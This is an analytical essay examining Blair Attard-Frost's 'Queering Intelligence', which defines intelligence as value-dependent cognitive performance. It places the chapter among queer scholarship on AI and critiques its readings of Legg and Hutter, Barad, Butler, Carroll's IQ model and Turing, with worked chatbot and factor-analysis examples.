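# Blair Attard-Frost's queer theory of intelligence as performance

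## What is "Queering Intelligence", and how does it fit among queer approaches to AI?

In the essay "Queering Intelligence", Blair Attard-Frost argues that intelligence is a kind of performance rather than a property of a person or machine. It comes about when an audience measures some cognitive activity in a particular context and judges it good by the audience's own values. Attard-Frost calls this "value-dependent cognitive performance". The essay is the first chapter of Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss's *Queer Reflections on AI*, an open-access volume that Routledge dates 2024. Attard-Frost's University of Alberta profile lists the chapter under July 2023, and later writers sometimes cite it by that year.

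Attard-Frost was a doctoral candidate in information studies at the University of Toronto when the chapter appeared. The contributor's note connects her research with her experience as a trans person working in start-ups, the public sector and higher education. She is now an assistant professor of political science at the University of Alberta, and in 2026 she became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, an appointment under Canada's national AI strategy, according to CIFAR's *Blair Attard-Frost*. She mainly studies AI governance, including what she calls "countergovernance", in which communities and workers contest the power of companies and states (Tech Policy Press, *Imagining AI Countergovernance*). She has also long been interested in intelligence. The episode notes for The Gradient's podcast *Blair Attard-Frost* (2023), an interview about Canada's AI strategy recorded eight months before its release,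 already listed the social construction of intelligence and "unintelligence" among her research topics.

The volume came out of two research groups at the Technical University of Dresden. Its editors wanted to do more than collect examples of biased systems and propose technical fixes. In their introduction, Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues discuss familiar cases, such as an Amazon recruitment algorithm that rated men above equally qualified women. They argue that the word "bias" makes such cases look like faults in the data. Somebody had to decide on the categories first, and more data will not undo that decision. They use "queer" to mean a critical practice that challenges concepts assumed to be natural and uniform. The chapters apply this practice to subjects as different as period-tracking apps, robots in art galleries and the history of neural networks.

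Attard-Frost applies queering to the word "intelligence", and three questions guide the chapter. The ontological question is what intelligence is and how anyone can identify it in action. The critical question is how to queer a definition of intelligence so that values other than the dominant ones can emerge. The practical question is how a definition affects the way people develop, manage and govern AI systems.

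The practical question is the reason a governance researcher would take up a problem of definition. Attard-Frost begins from a complaint common among policy researchers, that AI is hard to measure or regulate while nobody agrees on what the term covers. She treats this disagreement as a fact about intelligence and, instead of the usual remedy of a better list of abilities (learning, adapting, solving problems), writes a definition that leaves both the abilities and the values open. The practical question also gets the thinnest answer of the three. In the closing pages, she mostly points to other people's proposals for AI built around care, justice, community or sustainability, and describes putting such values into working systems as a challenge still to come.

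### Queering as a method

Queer communities have long used "queering" as a verb, usually to describe practices that expose and challenge a culture's assumption that everyone is heterosexual or identifies with the sex recorded at birth. Attard-Frost takes a more general sense of the word from Ann Light, a scholar of human-computer interaction, who in 2011 described queering as "a space-making exercise". As Attard-Frost presents Light's account, the designer or analyst exposes the assumptions behind a dominant view without replacing them with a new doctrine, so that other views have room to form.

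Attard-Frost turns this into a procedure in the essay. The analyst picks a kind of intelligence, such as the kind psychologists measure in individuals, and describes what activity counts, which values govern it and how people measure it. The analyst then refuses those values by default, asks what other values might exist, and leaves the answers open. The resulting table of questions includes what is lost when testers measure a person's linear reasoning or problem-solving but not other kinds of cognitive performance, and why machines should imitate human cognition at all. Attard-Frost writes that the questions are "intended to generate problems rather than solutions".

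Refusal by default is useful for finding assumptions because the analyst can set a value aside temporarily without first proving it harmful. It is much less useful for choosing a replacement, since two analysts could refuse the same value, propose opposite replacements and both follow the method correctly. The method also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the essay, because Light speaks of "a refusal to accept definition" and Attard-Frost offers a definition. She defends hers as "functionally and normatively agnostic", a form with blanks for the activity and the values, but this defence works only if the form itself is neutral.

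The essay challenges individualism, the value placed on economic usefulness, and the habit of judging everything else by human standards. It is not about bias against queer people, and none of the questions in its table mentions gender or sexuality. Gender enters mainly through Judith Butler's theory that repeated acts produce the identity they seem to express. Queer theory is often applied to subjects other than queer people. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) compares it in this respect to feminism, which is not only a tool for studying women. The paper's example is research on the expected timetable for marriage and children, which affects anyone who departs from it, whatever their sexuality.

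### Other queer work on AI

Much queer work on AI deals with harm to queer people. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that have outed people, exposed their former names, ranked queer content lower or been claimed to infer sexuality from faces. The paper is a case study of Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation that had grown to about 870 members in more than 47 countries. The group began with a president and officers but dropped those roles after two years, partly because no small set of people could represent such a varied community. Most of the organising now happens in open chat channels. In the group's 2021–22 survey of 252 people, 77% named a lack of community as an obstacle to entering AI, and 74% named a lack of role models. The respondents had already found such a group, so these figures may not hold for queer researchers in general.

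Unlike Attard-Frost's essay, this work concerns identifiable victims and involves an organisation that can give money, mentoring or advocacy. It also contains a conceptual argument close to hers. Ovalle and colleagues object that technical fairness methods generally treat queer identities as observable, discrete and fixed, because nobody can check how a system treats a group without first identifying who belongs to it. They question the measurement of queer people, while Attard-Frost questions the measurement of intelligence in anybody or anything.

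A second body of research looks at what happens when queer people use the technology. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists five weeks of free access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and held ten workshops with them. The artists tried 2,092 image prompts. They found the output relentlessly cheerful and biased against sexual content, and they worked around both problems, for instance by rewording prompts to get past moderation. One participant asked for images of "intimacy" 24 times, had five requests refused, and laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing, leaving gaps for the refused images. The researchers set up the models in February 2024, and newer ones surely differ in the details. The study remains relevant to Attard-Frost's argument because the artists were an audience with their own values, and a leading model often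 performed badly by those values. The researchers also discuss what "state-of-the-art" ought to mean.

Other artists reject generative AI. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists, of whom nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. All lived in the United States and had answered a form posted on social media, so the proportions are a poor guide to queer artists' views in general. The study is more informative about their reasons. The artists saw their work as made with and for other people, and thought generative AI cut their connection to those people. Taylor and colleagues connect this with a wider debate over whether marginalised groups should seek inclusion in a technology or refuse it.

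Attard-Frost's essay belongs with a smaller set of writings that rethink the concepts. *Undoing Gracia* (Turtle, Giaccardi and Bendor, 2025) rethinks the self. Grace Turtle built a simulated world and entered it alongside two AI characters modelled on parts of Turtle's own identity, until the three became hard to tell apart. An earlier version, *Queering AI* (Turtle, Bendor and colleagues, 2024), also cites Light and calls queering a strategy rather than an orientation or identity. It acknowledges that the language models' conventional storytelling limited what could happen in that world. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) stays closer to Butler's original subject, testing how language models perform gender when prompted and how people perceive the result. Its researchers decline to ask which performance is correct. Attard-Frost applies the same theory to intelligence, where the idea of correct performance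 is much harder to give up because tests and benchmarks depend on it.

### Earlier links between intelligence, gender and sexuality

Others had made parts of this argument before. Jack Halberstam's 1991 essay "Automating Gender" started from Alan Turing's imitation game, the 1950 test in which an interrogator questions hidden players by text. Halberstam suggested that gender, like computer intelligence, is a learned imitation that can come to look natural. In *Queer Affects at the Origins of Computation*, Gaboury (2022) treats the idea that intelligence is performative as central to Turing's work. On this view, intelligence is an effect that can be produced without inner awareness. Gaboury adds that Turing likened this quality to gender and thought of gender as equally changeable.

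The psychologist Peter Hegarty came to the subject from the history of IQ testing. Early American testers such as Lewis Terman and Henry Goddard assumed that sexual morality required a high IQ, and tested whether prostitutes scored lower than other women. Terman worried that gifted children might be "queer", and when some of the children he had classed as gifted engaged in homosexual acts, he used Freud's ideas to explain it. Hegarty concludes that the tests both pressed people towards a norm and singled out the gifted as a group whose difference government should accommodate, which complicates the usual critique of testing.

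Attard-Frost's bibliography lists none of the three. Gaboury's article came out in the year she was finishing the chapter (she last checked her web references in October 2022), so its absence is understandable. Omitting Hegarty is more serious. Attard-Frost names seven value systems at the root of intelligence testing, from Social Darwinism to classism, but doesn't include hostility to homosexuality. Her essay takes its method from queer theory but leaves out the part of the history that directly connects IQ with queerness.

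The idea that intelligence depends on context also has a precedent outside queer theory, in Barack and Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022). They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that since performance generally changes with context, the disposition belongs to the agent and its context together. They conclude that agents' intelligences are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Attard-Frost goes further in her account of success. Barack and Jaegle take the standard of success from the task, whereas she takes it from an audience with particular values and treats those values as part of what intelligence is. The essay's own contribution is that step, together with a scheme for applying it to people, machines, animals or organisations.

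### Keyes's challenge and the essay's reception

Os Keyes, a researcher on gender and technology, raises the hardest questions for this kind of writing in the closing chapter of the same book, *Queer Reflections on AI*. The chapter begins with the view of several scholars, including Keyes, that AI and queerness are fundamentally incompatible, because AI sorts things into formal classes and treats them accordingly, and queer lives tend not to stay in their classes. Keyes then qualifies this view, because people have always turned technologies against their designers' purposes.

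Attard-Frost does not share the strong version of the claim. If people choose the values built into AI, they can choose different ones, and she cites Indigenous scholars who imagine machines as kin. Still, the worry partly applies to her own theory, because an audience that judges one performance intelligent and another unintelligent is also sorting them, whichever values it uses.

Keyes also criticizes queer theorists. The volume's contributors write about a novel, an artwork, a "GIF essay" and the manifesto as a form, and Keyes would like to see more work with social movements and more hands-on building. One of Keyes's models is Phil Agre, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to do both design and critique. Keyes acknowledges that this is difficult, and gives the example of a queer-designed site for trans users that closed because there weren't enough people able to maintain it.

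Keyes discusses most of the other chapters by name but never mentions Attard-Frost's. The complaint about cultural objects wouldn't apply to it anyway, because its main texts are a psychologist's model of mental abilities and Turing's paper, both of which have shaped how people build and test things. The complaint about interpretation does apply, because Attard-Frost reads texts and ends with questions, without working alongside any of the people sorted by intelligence tests or trying out a different measure. Keyes's chapter also takes up an older criticism of queer theory, that opposing every norm has become a norm itself. Attard-Frost's refusal of dominant values by default is open to the same criticism.

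Little has been published about the essay. The most substantial response is a passage in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart's survey of the assumptions behind definitions of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). They welcome Attard-Frost's account for putting cognition back into its social setting, but raise two difficulties. The account may be harder to turn into a working measure or to use for comparing systems in different contexts. They also write that the aim of queering intelligence is "itself a normative one", which may conflict with other aims. Attard-Frost can readily accept the second point, since her theory holds that every account of intelligence reflects somebody's values. The first is more awkward for her, because she presents measurability as one of the three qualities that all intelligence has.

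## How does the theory turn intelligence into a performance?

Attard-Frost starts from a definition she wants to replace, that of the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they hold that intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In her chapter for Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues, Attard-Frost argues that this definition depends on three qualities that Legg and Hutter do not directly acknowledge. The first is embeddedness in action, meaning that intelligence appears in an agent's dealings with particular environments. The second is value dependency, because success depends on goals and goals depend on values. The third is measurability, because nobody can recognise an activity as intelligent without some measure of its quality. She concludes that if intelligence needs all three to be recognised, people ought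 to understand it as a type of performance.

The charge that these qualities go unacknowledged is only partly fair. Legg and Hutter looked for common features in ten definitions by psychologists. The psychologists treated intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with something outside it. They tied it to success, which implies a goal, and stressed learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter's definition combines these observations, so the environment and the goals are explicit. A recent survey, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), classifies their definition under "Intelligence as Agent-Environment Relationship".

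They say much less about who chooses the goals. In their framework, the environment sends the agent a reward signal indicating how good its situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The game's designer decides what a correct guess is worth, as does the designer of any environment used as a test. Attard-Frost has therefore found a real gap, because the definition depends on somebody setting the standard of success but leaves that person out.

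Attard-Frost's case is weakest on measurability. Legg and Hutter separate definitions of intelligence from tests of it when they discuss the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Attard-Frost is closer to Boring because she too makes measurement part of what intelligence is, and she adds that every measurement reflects the values of the people who make it.

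### The borrowed parts

The word "cognitive" in "value-dependent cognitive performance" comes from the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, who defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". According to the review *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, she reserves "thinking" for high-level reasoning, often in language, but finds cognition to some degree in all living things and many technical systems. Much of it is nonconscious, such as the processing that keeps a person's sense impressions coherent. Attard-Frost uses this broad account of cognition to include emotion and intuition among the activities that an audience might judge intelligent.

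Hayles counts even very simple programs as cognitive. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, she discusses a short program by the poet Nick Montfort that fills slots in lines of verse with words picked at random from lists (Hayles, 2019). She grants that the program doesn't understand what the words mean, but holds that it knows its data structures and grammatical categories, and even that it has beliefs and desires of a kind. Readers may well doubt that it has beliefs. Attard-Frost mainly needs the claim that a machine can be cognitive without being conscious, which lets her theory apply to chatbots whether or not they have experiences.

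For "performance", she follows a line of thought that Jocelyn Spence, a scholar of human-computer interaction, traced in 2016. It begins with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances, which include shared conventions, has made a promise. Judith Butler extended the idea from speech to dress, thought, consumption, sex and other social practices, and argued that social expectations shape such acts as people repeat them. For Butler, gender is a doing, but no subject exists who could "preexist the deed".

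Attard-Frost takes the idea of an audience from Richard Schechner, a founder of performance studies. In *What Is Performance?*, Schechner distinguishes being, which is existence, from doing, which is the activity of everything "from quarks to sentient beings". Performing is "showing doing", or pointing to an activity and displaying it. A person who does a sum in her head is doing something, and if she does it aloud for a teacher, she is also showing it. Attard-Frost concludes from this that a performance can make the performer's beliefs, values and abilities known to someone else.

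Schechner also lists ordinary uses of "perform". In business and sport it means doing something up to a standard, in the arts it means putting on a show, and in everyday life it means showing off or drawing attention to an action while others watch. Engineers who report an AI system's performance mean how well it meets a standard, and Legg and Hutter's definition supports only this sense. Attard-Frost's theory also needs a spectator. An activity can meet a standard without anyone displaying it, and much of the argument's plausibility comes from using one word for both meeting a standard and displaying an action.

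Attard-Frost draws on Karen Barad, a philosopher trained in physics, for the claim that performer, audience and measurement belong together. *Posthumanist Performativity* (Barad, 2003) replaces "interaction", which suggests two things that exist separately and then meet, with "intra-action", in which the relation gives things their boundaries and properties. Barad's model is an experiment in which light passing through two slits forms a wave pattern. If the experimenters alter the equipment to detect which slit each photon goes through, the pattern disappears. Barad follows the physicist Niels Bohr in attributing each result to the light and the apparatus together, and Attard-Frost applies the same idea to intelligence.

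Barad's account covers the whole universe, so Attard-Frost also needs a way to divide the subject up. She takes one from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. In 1976 Weizenbaum called intelligence "a meaningless concept in and of itself" and said it needed a frame of reference, a particular domain of thought and action. Attard-Frost defines a domain of intelligence as a set of similar cognitive activities that similar agents carry out in similar contexts. Individual human intelligence is one domain and AI is another, and she also mentions plants, animals and organisations. Someone has to decide which activities are similar enough to group together, and that decision is itself a choice about values.

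### Three dimensions and a chatbot

In any domain, Attard-Frost examines three dimensions that match her three qualities. The cognitive dimension covers the information processing. The normative dimension covers the values that influence it and the laws, policies and social norms that put those values into effect. The performative dimension covers ways to measure how well the activity meets those values, such as tests, questionnaires or a manager's observations.

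Attard-Frost illustrates the cognitive, normative and performative dimensions with a customer-service chatbot. On what she calls the conventional view, its intelligence lies in how well the chatbot itself processes what customers type, learns from past conversations and adapts to new kinds of request. Her analysis of the cognitive dimension also includes the human decisions involved in designing and running it. The normative dimension covers what the designers and users value and which rules govern the service, and the performative dimension covers the company's benchmarks for customer satisfaction and its quality checks.

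The chapter gives no figures and no case in which audiences disagree, so this example is invented. Two bots each receive the same 100 customer queries. A bot closes a query when it ends the conversation without passing the customer to staff. Bot A closes 90 queries and solves 60, while Bot B closes 70 and solves 68. All the solved queries are among the closed ones. The company cares about closures because it pays its staff by the hour, but the customers care about solutions.

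| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries closed | 90 | 70 |
| Queries solved | 60 | 68 |
| Company's ranking | 1st | 2nd |
| Customers' ranking | 2nd | 1st |

The ranking changed with the audience even though the counts stayed the same. Most audiences would care about both counts to some extent. Suppose an audience gives closures a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and solutions a weight of 1 − *w*. Bot A then scores 60 + 30*w* and bot B scores 68 + 2*w*, so A comes first whenever *w* is more than 2/7, or about 0.29. Suppose a third bot, C, closes 60 queries and solves 50. It scores 50 + 10*w*, which is below both the others at every weight. Value dependency therefore leaves the order of A and B open, but any audience that values only closures and solutions will rank C last. An audience that wanted something else, such as politeness, could still prefer C.

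Attard-Frost could fairly answer that "solved" is a judgement too. The company and the customers might define it differently and so get different counts. But once they agree on a definition, their values no longer affect how many queries meet it.

The example also shows an awkwardness in her version. She says the chatbot's intelligence must be measured as part of a wider cognitive system that includes the customers' abilities and values. A customer who explains a problem clearly makes the bot more likely to solve it. The customers are then part of both the performance and its audience, and it becomes unclear whose intelligence is being measured. A company choosing between A and B would avoid this problem by giving both bots the same customers, but that means isolating each bot's contribution after all.

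### Does measuring intelligence bring it about?

Attard-Frost argues from what intelligence needs "in order to be recognized" to a conclusion about what intelligence is, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The same inference would fail for temperature. Nobody can establish that a bath is at 40 degrees without an instrument, and people invented the scale, but the water was hot before anyone put a thermometer in it. No published critic seems to have raised this objection to her theory, though philosophers have long used similar comparisons to argue that a quantity is more than the procedure for measuring it.

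The best reply is that "intelligent" is a term of praise, unlike "40 degrees". A criminal conviction might be a closer comparison. A jury's verdict makes the defendant convicted, much as Austin's speaker makes a promise by saying so. The comparison works for the rankings in the chatbot example but not for the counts, because an audience's admiration for bot B doesn't solve anyone's billing problem, just as a jury's verdict doesn't bring about the burglary.

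A chess move that forces checkmate is good by the standards of chess even without an audience. Attard-Frost could accept this and say that an activity is intelligent relative to an audience's values if it *would* satisfy them when measured. This would keep value dependency, the more original part of her theory, but give up the claim that intelligence comes about only when a performer, an audience and a measurement come together.

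She could instead turn to Barad and deny that temperature exists independently of measurement either. But intelligence would then be a performance only in the sense that everything is. Such a general principle can't contribute much to a theory meant to explain what is peculiar about judging minds.

Attard-Frost misdescribes Barad's position, attributing to Barad the assumption that "objects themselves cannot be known" and contrasting the study of phenomena with the study of "unknowable objects-in-themselves". This is roughly Immanuel Kant's view, in which things as they really are lie behind appearances and cannot be known. Barad rejects this view and holds that nothing lies behind phenomena. In a footnote, Barad writes that "there are no noumena, only phenomena", using Kant's word for the unknowable things, and adds that phenomena in Barad's sense are not Kant's phenomena.

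Attard-Frost says Barad makes the assumption tacitly, so she may have meant it as criticism. But it is hard to attribute a tacit belief to Barad when the article explicitly denies it. Attard-Frost also adds the audience herself, since Barad's account of measurement doesn't require a spectator with values. Barad calls measurement "nothing more or less than a causal intra-action", which may not involve people, and describes the measured object as leaving a mark on whatever measures it.

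Attard-Frost's theory doesn't need the unknowable objects, and correcting the error helps it. Barad credits Bohr with preserving objective knowledge and avoiding relativism. Once the apparatus is in place, the result is determinate, and objectivity means being accountable to the marks left behind. For the chatbots, this means that the choice of measure can reflect somebody's values while the count itself remains a matter of fact.

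### Abilities that nobody is using

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence from performance. A person who knows Portuguese, for example, still knows it while asleep. This distinction counts against any theory in which intelligence exists only while it is being performed. Legg and Hutter write that an agent with no goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They set such intelligence aside as useless, but they don't deny that it could exist.

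This objection also appears to be missing from the published responses to the essay, but Attard-Frost partly concedes it. She says that the psychologist John Carroll "correctly acknowledges" that every ability is defined by "some kind of performance, or potential for performance", and a potential for performance is the same thing as competence.

She can reply that nobody observes potential directly. People infer it from past performances, and how much of it someone has depends on the setting. Someone who forgets appointments may keep them reliably with phone reminders, and the essay gives several similar examples. This reply works against anyone who thinks of ability as a fixed quantity inside the head, but it makes potential depend on context rather than eliminating it. Barack and Jaegle's definition of intelligence, as a disposition belonging to an agent and its context together, already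 allows for this. So does at least one reading of Barad. In *Phenomenon and Thing*, Bryant argues that things are defined by capacities or powers, which different interactions bring out in different ways.

Ordinary decisions also depend on potential. The company in the invented example has counts for 100 past queries, but it is choosing a bot to handle tomorrow's queries. It therefore needs to estimate what each bot can do with queries it has not yet received.

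### Performance and performativity

Butler has objected more than once to readers conflating performance with performativity. Lynne Segal and Peter Osborne interviewed Butler in 1993, and Radical Philosophy published the interview as *Gender as Performance* (1994). In extracts reposted by the blogger kolarik (2008) in *Egy régi interjú J. B*, Butler says that performance "presumes a subject" while performativity "contests the very notion of the subject". Butler also complains that readers had turned drag, which was meant as an example of performativity, into the model for all of it. In *Bodies That Matter*, as quoted in the essay *Theory That Matters*, Butler writes that reducing one concept to the other "would be a mistake".

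In a video transcript, Milne Publishing's *Appendix A*, Butler explains that calling gender "performed" usually means that somebody has taken on a role, whereas calling it "performative" means that acting, walking and talking in certain ways have effects and build up the impression of being a man or a woman.

Attard-Frost quotes Butler's denial that a subject exists before the deed, but then defines domains of intelligence by grouping "similar cognitive agents", who presumably exist before anyone groups them. Butler distinguishes performance, which presupposes a subject, from performativity, and by that distinction Attard-Frost's theory is one of performance. This objection relies on Butler's published words, but Butler wasn't discussing intelligence, and nobody seems to have used them to criticize the essay.

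In Attard-Frost's defence, she takes her definition of performance from Schechner, and performance and performativity have never been wholly separate ideas. Butler (1988) opens *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution* by observing that philosophers' talk of "acts" has associations with theories of performance and acting. Combining the two ideas is therefore legitimate, but Butler's work adds little to the argument. A fully performative theory would make the bolder claim that repeated testing and sorting help to produce the intelligent people whom the tests appear to discover. For example, a school might label a seven-year-old gifted and give her harder books and more attentive teachers, which then help her score well at ten. Researchers could test this by following children who fell just above and just below the cut-off for the label. Attard-Frost offers no evidence of that kind, and her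 definition would stand even if labelling had no effect.

### Can an agnostic definition criticise anyone?

Attard-Frost's definition is widely applicable because it is neutral about values. Under this definition, somebody who meets a eugenicist's standards therefore gives an intelligent performance for that audience, in the same sense as somebody who meets the standards of a disability-rights group. The definition can't show that either set of values is harmful.

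She nevertheless calls the norms in Carroll's model harmful. She also writes, of automated warfare, that activities which look intelligent on a battlefield may "reveal themselves" as unintelligent in a broader context that includes more values. "Reveal" is too strong for an agnostic, because on her definition the generals and their critics are two audiences who disagree, and preferring the broader view is a further value that needs its own defence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues came close to this point in *Unsocial Intelligence* when they remarked that the aim of queering is itself normative. The more specific complaint, that the definition can't support the essay's criticisms, seems not to have appeared in print.

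The best answer is to use Attard-Frost's definition to identify which values a test rewards, and a separate moral argument to condemn them. A lawyer can likewise agree that a statute is valid law and still call it unjust, and nobody expects the definition of "law" to prove the injustice. In the chatbot example, the customers can point out that bot A closed 30 queries without solving them, and the company has to accept the number. Defining intelligence won't settle whether the company ought to care, because that is a question about how companies should treat people.

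The moral argument also needs evidence from outside the theory. *The Problem with Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion to Attard-Frost's, that the concept of intelligence is highly value-laden, but bases it on the history of people using the concept to justify patriarchy, colonial rule and scientific racism. Attard-Frost cites some of this history, which supports her charge of harm much better than her definition does because it concerns what particular people did with the concept and whom they used it against.

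## Do the essay's criticisms of IQ theory and of Turing hold up?

Attard-Frost tries out her method on two influential theories: the model of individual human intelligence that the American psychologist John Carroll published in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), and, for AI, Turing's imitation game. Her criticism of Carroll is partly right, though her best point is not the one she stresses. She misstates the rules of the imitation game, and her charges of anthropocentrism and utilitarianism apply more to the game than to Turing himself.

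### Carroll's three strata

Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results from earlier research using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying variables that may explain many correlations. His model has three layers (strata). The bottom layer contains narrow abilities such as memory span and perceptual speed. The middle layer contains eight broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (knowledge built up through learning). The top layer is general intelligence.

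The top layer is there because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose researchers give a large group a vocabulary test, a number-series test and a memory test. In the simplest model, each person's score on a test is a general factor, *g*, multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for memory, the correlations are 0.56 (vocabulary and number series), 0.48 (vocabulary and memory) and 0.42 (number series and memory).

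In practice, researchers start with the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Here, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 is 0.64, and the square root of that is the vocabulary test's loading, 0.8. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for series and 36% for memory.

Three correlations can't test the model, because three loadings will fit them exactly. With a fourth test, four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, and they may not be able to. When one factor isn't enough, researchers add narrower ones. If those factors correlate, researchers can analyse their correlations in the same way. Carroll built his hierarchy by repeating this step.

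### The three charges

In her chapter for Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues, Attard-Frost argues that Carroll's model reproduces three harmful norms. It measures people by standardised tasks done alone. It extrapolates from those tasks to a "general intelligence" covering all possible cognitive performances. And it upholds capitalist individualism by treating the most intelligent people as those best able to put their abilities to economic use.

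The first charge is accurate as a description, although whether standardised tasks are harmful depends on how people use the scores. The second is overstated. The general factor in Carroll's model is what a wide range of mental tests have in common, and it leaves a lot out. In the example above, it leaves 64% of the variation in memory scores unexplained, and the tests didn't cover skills such as calming a frightened child. The second charge does apply to people who treat an IQ score as a measure of the whole mind, a mistake that the name "general intelligence" encourages.

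Attard-Frost bases the third charge on a passage about policy late in Carroll's book. Carroll worries that technical economies are making jobs more demanding, and that a "substantial portion of the population" may not have the necessary abilities or be able to develop them. Attard-Frost is right that Carroll takes the employers' requirements as given. But he is applying his model there, and he derived its strata from correlations between test scores, without using wages. A socialist government could use the same model to decide which schools need more tutors.

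Values come in before the factor analysis, when somebody decides what to test. Factor analysis can only find factors among the abilities that researchers thought worth measuring, and schools, armies and employers had their own reasons for wanting some abilities measured. Attard-Frost complains that Carroll never discusses how these measures became standard. This is her best point against him, and it doesn't depend on any claim about capitalism.

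### The history of testing and what scores predict

The early history of IQ testing is more mixed than Attard-Frost's list of oppressive value systems suggests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to identify French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and Binet objected to the idea that intelligence was a fixed quantity. Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman then brought the test to the United States and used it for eugenics. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had classed as "feeble-minded" based partly on an intelligence test.

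This history is a good reason to watch what institutions do with IQ scores, but it can't show that the scores carry no information. That depends on whether they predict anything. *Intellectual Assessment* (2019), a handbook chapter, reports that they correlate highly with academic achievement, occupational success, health and mortality. The review *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* also finds consistent relationships with academic and job performance. It describes the tests as measures of acquired knowledge and skill, whereas the eugenicists thought they were measuring an inborn quantity.

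Researchers dispute how strongly intelligence test scores correlate with job performance. For many years psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after statistical corrections. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance, and one of 0.51 for about 26%.

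Much of the argument is about a correction for range restriction. Employers tend to hire high scorers, so scores vary less among employees than in the population, and the correlation between scores and performance among employees is too low. For example, if employees' scores have 67% of the population's spread, the standard formula for direct selection raises a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.29. The 2023 analysis made this correction only for studies that tested people before following their performance, not for studies of people already in the job.

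Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, had already criticized that choice when Sackett's group made it in earlier work. They point out that the manual for a large US government test battery reports the spread of scores in each sample, and that this spread was restricted in many samples of existing employees. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that the lower estimates don't account for job complexity. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) argued against the lower estimates again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

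Ones and Viswesvaran have a strong point about the samples whose spread is known, but it doesn't settle how much correction this century's studies need. This matters because, on the lower estimates, cognitive ability is no longer the best predictor of job performance. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may do better. Both sides still find a positive correlation, which Attard-Frost's history of bad values doesn't explain.

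Her theory is more useful when applied to what the tests predict. "Job performance" in this research usually means a supervisor's rating, so one audience's measure is predicting another audience's judgement, and the two audiences may share prejudices. The correlation also varies with the setting. If the corrected values in the 2023 analysis follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about zero and 0.44. Shared prejudice is a much less complete explanation of the link between test scores and mortality, because death isn't a matter of opinion, although prejudice can affect how people live and what care they get.

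### A general factor without a general cause

Psychologists have a more technical objection to Carroll that would have strengthened Attard-Frost's argument. A factor summarises correlations, and the same correlations can arise in several ways. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept *g* as a summary of test scores but consider it much more controversial whether *g* is a real psychological or biological quantity. They compare intelligence to a group of lakes in which those with cleaner water might also have more fish and more kinds of plant. A factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but biologists wouldn't need to look for a single cause, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

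Their alternative is called mutualism. Each mental process grows towards a limit of its own, and progress in one process helps the others. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. The rate of growth of process *i* is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is its current level, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much process *j* helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from the other processes.

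Consider a model with just two processes, reasoning and vocabulary, in which each helps the other with a strength of 0.3. Two children both have a reasoning limit of 10, but one has a vocabulary limit of 10 and the other has 20. The first child's reasoning settles at about 14.3 and the second's at about 17.6, because the second child's larger vocabulary helps more. If the two limits vary equally and are unrelated across a whole population, the final levels of reasoning and vocabulary still correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. This is almost the same as the 0.56 that a general factor produced in the earlier example, although this model has no general factor.

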